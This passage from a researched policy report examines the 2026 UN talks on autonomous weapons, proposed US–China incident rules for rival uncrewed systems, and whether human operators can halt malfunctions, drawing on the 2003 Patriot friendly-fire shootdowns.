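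The next morning, the chair circulated a revised draft that no longer contained a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In the United Nations transcript of that session, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil were among those that regretted the deletion. The draft kept the requirements of predictability, reliability and traceability, although Chile complained that it no longer gave explainability equal status.

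Most delegations that spoke on 3 September said they could accept this version or were close to doing so. Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would be hard to support if weakened further. Even the American delegate said it seemed a robust enough basis for moving forward, and described the remaining work as mainly a technical matter of stating the law correctly.

### The last day of the expert talks

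The largest deletions came after that. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the final 15 hours and removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a longer summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that the diplomats also removed references to ethics and to human review of AI-identified military targets before a strike. The meeting was closed, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

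The newspaper relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen, but other evidence supports its account. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, and Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. These accounts do not show which of the two countries asked for each deletion. Russia had objected publicly to the predictability wording two days earlier, so it very likely wanted that change.

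According to Human Rights Watch, the final report does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed its scope from international law in general to international humanitarian law. It kept the working characterisation of these weapons, the principle that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply.

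The report also retains part of the idea behind predictability. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring predictability, because a commander might understand a large swarm well enough to know that nobody can predict what it will do next.

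It is less clear what happened to the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the losses, but the United States had opposed it as a separate prohibition. If it was dropped, the general restriction on weapons that cannot comply with IHL would still cover many of the same cases.

The deactivation clause probably survived in some form. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the press summaries report its removal, and the chair said the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement. If the clause still offers a choice between override and self-deactivation, or only recommends them, it does not guarantee that a person can stop a malfunctioning weapon.

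Turkey joined the consensus only after its delegate said, in a 4 September statement recorded by the United Nations, that "must" in the text reflects each state's existing obligations and creates no new ones. The delegate also said that the references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Supporters of a treaty could accept that second point, since the ICRC itself would allow weapons that deactivate themselves.

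Neither the December text nor the clauses that states publicly debated in the later drafts mention interaction between autonomous systems, whether friendly or hostile. The December text came closest by recommending realistic simulations of a weapon's use in operational environments. A state could include an adversary's autonomous systems in those simulations, but the text did not recommend this. Even if the supporters of the July draft had won every argument in September, they would have had no specific rule on interactions between two states' autonomous weapons.

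### The November Review Conference

Human Rights Watch still considered the September report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, so attention turned to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Jurist reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. By September, 76 states, including some outside the CCW, had supported moving to negotiations. The difference does not show that 22 more states had joined them, because the count of 98 includes states that were only open to negotiating.

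Support made little difference under the consensus rule. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the British campaign group Article 36 had earlier called a veto by Russia, the United States or others "possible (bordering on likely)". The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), a critic of the outcome who publishes a newsletter on the laws of war.

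Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. One suggested sentence would have had the protocol mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

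The majority made further concessions on Friday night, agreeing to replace "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation is said to have insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, delegates had removed both the word and the mention from the text.

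States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The experts will draft its provisions and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Because both decisions require consensus, any party can block a rule during the drafting and later keep the result from becoming law.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Both reactions have some merit. The experts previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, and they now have to write the instrument itself. But the mandate does not guarantee that the instrument will ban unpredictable weapons or require human override.

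### Objections to a treaty

Russia's complaint that the key terms are vague is partly justified. A weapon can be predictable enough for one task and far too erratic for another, and removing the word "adequate" from the draft left a standard that no real weapon could fully meet. But this is a reason to define predictability, and Russia offered to work on a definition. States could, for example, require a minimum share of correct target selections in tests under stated conditions. Such a standard would be much harder to write for encounters with an adversary's systems.

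The United States objects that a treaty should not create new prohibitions where existing ones already apply. Supporters answer that states do not all read existing law the same way or have the same treaty obligations. Turkey, for example, has not joined Additional Protocol I and does not accept that the text's wording reflects settled customary law. A new treaty would at least give all its parties the same rules. The ICRC also acknowledges that some of its proposals, including the ban on targeting people, go beyond existing IHL. The disagreement over those proposals is about whether new limits are worth the military disadvantage, and legal analysis alone cannot resolve it.

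A treaty would also be difficult to verify. A state can change a weapon's software in minutes, and Turkey stated on the record that the September report should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. Without access to these, inspectors could perhaps watch an operator override a weapon but could not confirm that the weapon behaves predictably. Supporters can point out that the CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system either. Even an unverified rule would give military lawyers and procurement officials a reason to reject a design.

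The most serious difficulty is that the states building these weapons may never join a treaty. Løvold concludes that supporters will now have to pursue binding rules outside the CCW, in a forum where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the issue in other forums would be counterproductive. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is the obvious precedent for going ahead despite such objections, although China, Russia and the United States did not join it.

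Such a treaty could protect many civilians from the weapons of the states that joined, but it would help less in an encounter between rivals. If only one of the two navies in the strait had joined, it would have to withdraw its patrol boats or make them more predictable, which would lower the risk of a clash. The other navy could keep its boats unchanged, without telling anyone how they respond to an approaching vessel.

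## The view that states must agree on how their autonomous systems behave towards each other

Even if both navies joined a treaty, neither would know how the other's boats would behave. People who hold the third view see this as the central problem. The danger arises when two states' systems interact, so they want the states to manage it together by agreeing on rules of behaviour like those that keep ships from colliding. Many of the detailed proposals come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

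### How rival systems could escalate

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official who works at CNAS, made the case in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). The paper starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In this theory, the parts of a complex system can affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw. If one failure can also trigger the next before anyone can step in, a serious accident is bound to happen eventually.

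Everyone at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, but a military system also faces an enemy. Rivals do not share their algorithms, each pushes the other to act faster, and each looks for ways to hack or deceive the other's machines. Scharre warned that unexpected interactions between such systems could lead to a "flash war" that spirals out of human control.

The term recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes. Automated trading made the fall worse, although investigators have disagreed about what started it. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop too quickly. In war, as Scharre points out, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", so militaries have to build their own circuit breakers.

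Most military encounters are probably slower than the comparison with trading programs implies. Those programs react within milliseconds, while two patrol boats may need minutes to close on each other, which leaves some time for a person to intervene. The comparison fits better once missiles are in the air or swarms meet at short range.

Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, explain why one state cannot easily solve the problem alone. A military that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that does not, so both may hand decisions to machines even if neither wants to. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Similar fears could lead both sides to cut testing short. A state that shows restraint therefore risks falling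 behind unless its rival shows restraint too.

Autonomous systems also make an incident harder to interpret. If an uncrewed boat fires on a foreign ship, the ship's government may not know whether the other side's leaders intended the attack, the boat malfunctioned, or it followed its programming in a situation nobody had considered. If the boat has lost its communications link, its own government may be unable to recall it even after agreeing to a ceasefire.

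A ban on some weapons would leave much of this danger in place, because even an unarmed drone that crosses a border can make a crisis worse.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

Horowitz and Scharre suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Their main model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after negotiations that began in 1967. The two countries' warships and aircraft had been harassing each other at close range, and both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war.

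The agreement regulated what the two sides' ships did when they met, not how many ships each side could have or how it armed them. Ships had to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, and could not simulate an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. They used agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. Each side gave notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of actions that would endanger shipping or aircraft. The two navies met regularly to discuss incidents.

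*Autonomy and International Stability* (Shugart, 2024) reports that collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe but did not stop. Soviet warships were still "shouldering" (pushing against) American ships in the 1980s. The agreement came during a general thaw between the two countries, so it may not account for all of the improvement.

Similar arrangements between the United States and China have a weaker record. The two countries signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and a memorandum on safe air and sea encounters in 2014, yet dangerous encounters continued. One reason may be that they disagree about whose waters they are in. Shugart expects China to see an incident in the Taiwan Strait as taking place in its own waters, while the United States would see it as a challenge to freedom of navigation.

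### The proposed rules

The incidents agreement would be the framework for most of the other measures. It could include rules for encounters, information sharing about deployments in disputed areas, and regular talks between the militaries. Horowitz and Scharre do not think it has to be legally binding, but they want it in writing so that everyone knows what to expect.

In the strait, for example, the two navies could agree that an autonomous boat within two nautical miles of a foreign vessel must hold its course and speed except to avoid a collision. The rule would stop each manoeuvre from causing another, without either navy revealing its code.

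#### Limits on automatic return of fire

Under a "shoot-second posture", an autonomous system would fire only after someone had fired at it. Horowitz and Scharre argue that the result could be stable if every state adopted this rule. A state could also adopt the rule on its own by announcing that its boats will fire back if attacked, which would warn others not to shoot at them.

States would also need to settle what a craft may do after losing contact with its operators. Scharre described three options. A "fail-safe" craft may attack only targets that people have already approved, and may not use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" craft may also defend itself with limited, proportional force. A "fail-deadly" craft may choose and attack new targets. A shoot-second rule would allow the first two options but not the third.

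The rule works only if each boat correctly recognises an attack. A boat that mistook a flare or a sensor fault for incoming fire would shoot as if in reply, although nobody had attacked it. The agreement would then allow the boat it hit to fire back. States could reduce this danger by limiting the first response and requiring a person to approve anything further, though a boat with no working link could not receive that approval.

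#### Notified operating zones

States could tell each other where they plan to operate autonomous systems, or agree to keep them out of certain areas. Horowitz and Scharre mention demilitarised zones, airliner routes and places where territorial claims overlap. Shugart suggests exclusion zones specifically for armed uncrewed systems.

States are often least willing to accept limits in the areas where a clash is most likely, because keeping drones out of disputed waters might look like giving up a claim to them. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect zones to work best where states already acknowledge a dispute and have arrangements for avoiding clashes. On the border between India and China, for example, agreements did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but troops mostly fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms, which probably saved lives.

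#### Signals that a craft is autonomous

Paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts could show that a craft is operating autonomously. A captain who recognised the signal would know that the craft might not understand a spoken warning, and that an odd manoeuvre might not be a deliberate threat.

A signal that shows whether a craft is autonomous is hard to make both simple and accurate, because a craft can switch between remote control and autonomy during a mission. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal. States might also lie. A navy could mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous, ram a rival's ship with it and blame the software.

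#### Direct lines for announcing a malfunction

Shugart recommends a way for states to indicate that they have lost control of an uncrewed system. Similarly, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require already shows two red lights at night. An autonomous boat could broadcast such a warning automatically if it detected its own fault. Its government could then use a hotline to explain what had happened.

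A phone call is too slow to stop an exchange of fire that lasts seconds, but it could prevent retaliation afterwards, though only if the other side believed the caller. Scharre illustrates the problem with a false alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Calling Washington on the hotline set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis would not have settled the matter, because American officials would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one. Similarly, a state that had attacked on purpose could claim a malfunction. Such a claim would be more convincing if the state also withdrew its other boats of the same type, because a state planning a further attack would be reluctant to do that.

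China may not answer the call. Shugart writes that China often rejected American efforts to restore military communication links, apparently because it treats them as a reward for good behaviour. So the links may be missing when relations are worst.

### Whether rules for crews would work for machines

Machines are in one way better suited to such rules than human crews. Programmers can code a minimum distance exactly, and an autonomous boat will not break it out of anger or bravado. But a human captain can depart from a rule that no longer makes sense, and the boat's programming may not allow for that.

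An adversary could also exploit restraint that it knows about. If a navy's boats never fire first, an enemy can surround them, block their path or try to seize them. It might also provoke them just to see how they react, which Shugart calls collecting "stimulative intelligence". Predictability makes accidents less likely, but Scharre acknowledges that it also lets rivals manipulate a system. Waiting to be attacked could be especially dangerous at sea, where Shugart expects the side that first attacks effectively to win.

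Proponents reply that they mainly intend the rules for peacetime and crises, not for a war that has already started. Shugart's proposals would let either side exempt its systems from nearly all of the measures at any time. The main exception is a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Proponents add that restraint is less dangerous when no crew is at risk, because a navy that loses an uncrewed boat to a first shot loses only equipment.

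Another reply is that states should choose rules that nobody gains by breaking. Horowitz and Scharre compare a declared rule to driving on the right, since a driver who ignores it is likely to crash too. But they also give an example of a rule that failed because the advantage of ignoring it was too great. In the First World War, the prize law that governed attacks on shipping required submarines to surface, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

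Rules on safe distances seem closer to the driving example. A shoot-second rule looks more like the submarine example once leaders expect a war, and a right to suspend the rule could let it lapse when it is most needed. Shugart accepts that states may set the measures aside in a full-blown crisis, but hopes that following them in normal times will make such a crisis less likely.

Verification is also difficult. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with nuclear missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will behave safely, and methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are not yet conclusive enough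 to serve as one.

Horowitz and Scharre reply that other states can see how a craft behaves even if they cannot inspect its code. This answer works for some of the proposals better than others, judging by Shugart's lists of what outsiders could and could not readily verify:

| Proposed rule | What another state could check | What it could not readily check |
|---|---|---|
| Safe manoeuvres | Position, speed and conduct in routine encounters | What the craft would do in an emergency |
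| Limits on return of fire | Whether some craft carry weapons, and of what type | Whether the craft would respond to an attack or close approach with lethal force |
| Operating zones | Whether a craft it has detected is inside the zone | How many small or hard-to-detect craft are there |
| Signals of autonomy | Whether the craft shows the agreed lights, markings or broadcasts | Whether the craft is really autonomous or under remote control |

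Rules on manoeuvres and zones therefore look the most promising. If the other side's boats behaved well in routine encounters for years, a navy would have some reason to trust them, but it would still know little about how they respond to gunfire, and a software update could suddenly change that response.

The evidence for all these measures is thin, consisting mostly of agreements between human crews and a tabletop exercise that tested the options in Shugart's study in a hypothetical crisis. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a CNAS workshop on confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps such as these that reduce the risk of an unintended war. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, had given CNAS $100,000 to study the idea of an autonomous incidents agreement. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on such measures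 for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before it.

### What governments have agreed

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have accepted rules of this kind. The exchanges between the United States and China in 2026 were about AI more generally.

In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They went somewhat further when President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety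 channel*, 2026).

The channel could become the direct line that proponents want. But the American announcement uses only the term "SI incidents" and the Chinese one only "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, so it is unclear whether a collision between two military drones would count. Lonergan notes that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and regards them as confidence-building measures, not arms control. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

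Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His fuller wording, in a television interview, was that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

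The word "major" could exclude the encounters that worry Scharre most. An exchange of fire between two patrol boats would probably not count as a major military action at first, and by the time it did, their governments might already be deciding whether to retaliate.

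## Whether a human can stop a malfunction in time

All three views rely to some extent on a human operator who can step in. The record suggests that people can stop a weapon when the fault is visible and they have minutes to act, but that a working stop button may make no difference when they have only seconds. In the best-documented failures, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, although its crews had some means of preventing both losses.

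### The steps between a fault and a halt

For an override to work, the fault has to become visible, and a person has to notice it, understand it, decide to intervene and send the command. The weapon then has to receive the command and carry it out. These steps mostly happen one after another, so their delays add up, and a failure at any step defeats the override.

The operator may not be able to see the fault. If a weapon mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, its screen will show a military truck. The operator can detect the mistake only with information from another source, such as a second sensor or a list of expected traffic. A crew may not know that its own equipment has failed. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a Houthi cruise missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting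 Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft was not working, and that the sailors on watch did not know.

Malfunctions are hard to notice because supervision is usually dull. Michael Vane, the general in charge of the US Army's air defence centre after the Patriot incidents, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, quotes him in a memoir. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert through long uneventful periods.

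An operator who notices something odd still has to work out what the machine is doing. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), cites aerospace research in which more automation sometimes increased the user's mental workload and made events harder to follow. A poor display makes this worse. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power centre, argues that no amount of training can compensate for a display that obscures what the automation is doing and how much control the human has.

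Automation bias mainly affects the operator's decision whether to intervene. An operator with a vague doubt has to overrule a machine that has produced a definite result and has usually been right. The operator also has a reason to let the machine fire, because if they halt a defence and the incoming missile is real, the crew may die within seconds.

The command may then fail to arrive. The enemy may be jamming the radio. Even without jamming, bandwidth can be limited and signals can be delayed or intermittent, which Hepworth and colleagues list among the problems of working with military robots. The weapon may also be out of range, as Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. Messages between people can fail too. Sailors on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and the ship launched a second missile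 at another F/A-18, missing it by one or two plane lengths. A crew supervising an autonomous weapon could miss a cease-fire call in the same way, although in this case the ship's captain, not an autonomous weapon, had decided to shoot.

Finally, a weapon may still do harm after it responds to a stop command. The command prevents further launches, but it cannot bring back a shell, and it affects a missile already in flight only if the designers built the missile to receive an abort signal. A software fault could also disable the part of the program that handles the stop command. A separate circuit that cuts power to the firing mechanism would avoid that problem.

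### Two illustrations of the time available

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 3 kilometres away, closing at 600 metres a second. It will hit in 3,000 ÷ 600 = 5 seconds. Suppose also that the display needs one second to show the track, and the operator needs one second to notice it, two to judge whether it is really a missile, half a second to decide and half a second to press a button. These steps take all five seconds, which leaves no time for the command to reach the weapon.

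The real margin is smaller because the ship has to destroy the missile some distance away. If the gun must hit it at least 1 kilometre out, the crew has about 3.3 seconds. An operator who suspects that the track is a friendly aircraft has no more time, since the display shows the same speed and distance either way. With so little time, the useful human decision comes earlier, when someone chooses whether to switch on the automatic mode, for example while friendly aircraft are due to return.

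Delay does a different kind of damage when many weapons share a fault. The number of attacks before a halt is:

**attacks = number of units × attacks per unit per second × delay in seconds**

Suppose 50 drones share a fault that makes each one attack a wrong target every ten seconds, and a human halts them 40 seconds after the first wrong attack. The drones would make 50 × 0.1 × 40 = 200 wrong attacks in that time. One drone with the same fault and the same delay would make four.

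This illustration assumes that every drone has the fault and carries at least four munitions, and it counts attacks rather than casualties. If each munition takes 20 seconds to reach its target and nobody can recall it, 100 of the 200 will still be in the air when the command takes effect. Cutting the delay to ten seconds would reduce the total from 200 attacks to 50, which would still be a disaster if the targets were civilian vehicles.

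### The Patriot incidents of March and April 2003

Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon in supervised operation. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, whereas Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

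During the invasion of Iraq, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units and four allies deployed another 22. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, the units' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

#### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As the aircraft began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew fired and killed both airmen.

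The most detailed public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the Army should have based the criteria on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

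A second check failed. "Identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio query, and friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply to the encrypted query, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a loss of power might also have prevented a reply to that query.

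The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how the system's designers treated human performance, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the whole encounter and the final decision. The inquiry's figure seems better supported because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides.

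The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and said the crew had followed existing procedures, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

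The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests that a person approved the shot. If so, the crew had more control than supervised operation requires, but the extra control did not prevent the launch.

#### The F-16 that fired on a battery

Two days later, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. The pilot assumed it was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, according to an article from The Register preserved in the AI Incident Database.

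Much less is public about this incident. The Defense Science Board's summary confirms only that the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy missile system, and it does not give the time for the decision. CBS News counted the incident among three known cases in which Patriot failed to tell friend from enemy, although here the Patriot crew had no launch to cancel. An override that can only cancel launches does not prevent someone else from mistaking radar tracking for the start of an attack. The crew could have prevented the attack only by realising that their radar was tracking a friendly aircraft and stopping the tracking.

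#### The US Navy F/A-18

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile. The battery reported it to a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Each report made the others seem more reliable. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) describes these findings by Central Command.

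According to Hawley, commanders wanted a second look before any launch after the loss of the Tornado, so they kept the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. When the missile track appeared, the tactical director at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at a hostile track, so under this precaution the order to prepare was enough to cause a launch. The director either did not know that the batteries were in that mode or forgot.

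Someone could have aborted the missiles in flight. An Army board decided there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considered this judgment hindsight, since the crews had followed their Army training and probably did not know they were shooting at an aircraft. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action. The public accounts do not give the time available to abort, but the two batteries' detections were seconds apart, which suggests that it was short.

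#### Whether radar interference produced false tracks

Hawley's 2017 account attributes the false missile track on 2 April to electromagnetic interference with the radar. On this explanation, the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby, so nobody had misread the jet's own track. The interference might have come from other Patriot radars, in which case each radar could have worked normally when tested alone.

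Some support for this comes from Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot battery and described operators seeing spurious tracks labelled as ballistic missiles. His account shows that false tracks occurred, but not what caused them. Central Command's summary says that the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile, and Hawley's own 2007 study also describes the F/A-18 as misclassified. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, but its public summary does not mention interference and warns that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

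Interference is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the loss of the F/A-18. The loss of the Tornado can be explained without it, because the Tornado was a real aircraft that matched the computer's criteria and did not answer the IFF query. If interference did mislead both batteries on 2 April, their agreement was very weak evidence that the tracks were accurate, because one disturbance could have produced both. A crew that wants to check a doubtful track needs a different kind of sensor, not another radar of the same type.

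### What changed after 2003, and how crews performed in tests

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that permission. Hawley writes that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

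The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to the encrypted IFF system, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's main actions. The Army added checks before firing, trained crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them to question the computer's classifications.

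The Army also rewrote the software and tested it in 2006 with a larger command post, where more people could see the airspace before anyone fired. The test unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, and Hawley's team evaluated its performance. The crews completed their training exercises without reaching the required standard. During the test, shootdowns of simulated friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

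Hawley does not say how often they occurred. Because the crews were undertrained, the test could not show how much of the problem remained in the new software and command post. It does show that a better display and an extra layer of approval do not help much if the people using them are not ready. More than a decade after the war, Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script, which is when the operator's judgement matters most.

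Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and may be inclined to see later events as confirmation. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion about excessive trust, and the British inquiry also criticised the training. *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases, puts more weight on how militaries buy and develop software. The explanations are compatible, because tests before the war had already shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks, yet the developers did not fully fix the problem and the Army did not teach operators about it.

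These tests concerned crews supervising air defence batteries. One person supervising 50 drones would probably have a harder job, because they would first have to identify which drone was malfunctioning. The operator could avoid this search by halting all 50 at the first sign of trouble, but a commander may not want that in the middle of a battle.

### The case for supervised defences

Defenders of supervised weapons can cite decades of use. Even the ICRC regards supervised ship and vehicle defences as evidence that armed forces already limit autonomous weapons in practice, though not always well enough.

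In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

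The record looks much worse if one counts shots instead of flights. Two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very low error rate per flight made friendly aircraft a substantial share of the targets. Neither rate measures the classifier's accuracy precisely, because not every flight passed near a battery and the figures leave out false tracks that crews rejected. The 18 percent figure is more relevant to an operator deciding whether to override, because when Patriot identified a target to engage, there was much more reason for doubt than the system's overall reliability suggested.

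Hawley still supports highly automated air defence for some purposes. If an enemy launches many ballistic missiles at once, a crew that insists on examining each one may be overwhelmed, so too little trust in the machine can be as deadly as too much. An object that looks like a ballistic missile is also unlikely to be friendly, provided the radar is tracking something real.

Organisations can also do better or worse with similar equipment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws this lesson by comparing the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. Better practice does not prevent every failure, since the Gettysburg is an Aegis ship. In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames a lack of joint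 training, weak cohesion in the strike group and sailors who did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Navy officers also told The War Zone that the fault in identifying friendly aircraft affected other ships, and that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

The long service record would be more persuasive if militaries published how often operators cancelled a wrong attack in time. Accidents lead to inquiries, but the public may never hear about a successful override, so the known cases probably make supervision look less effective than it is. But most of the long-serving systems are defences with a crew close by, so their record is weak evidence about weapons that search for targets far from their operators.

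### Limits that work without an operator

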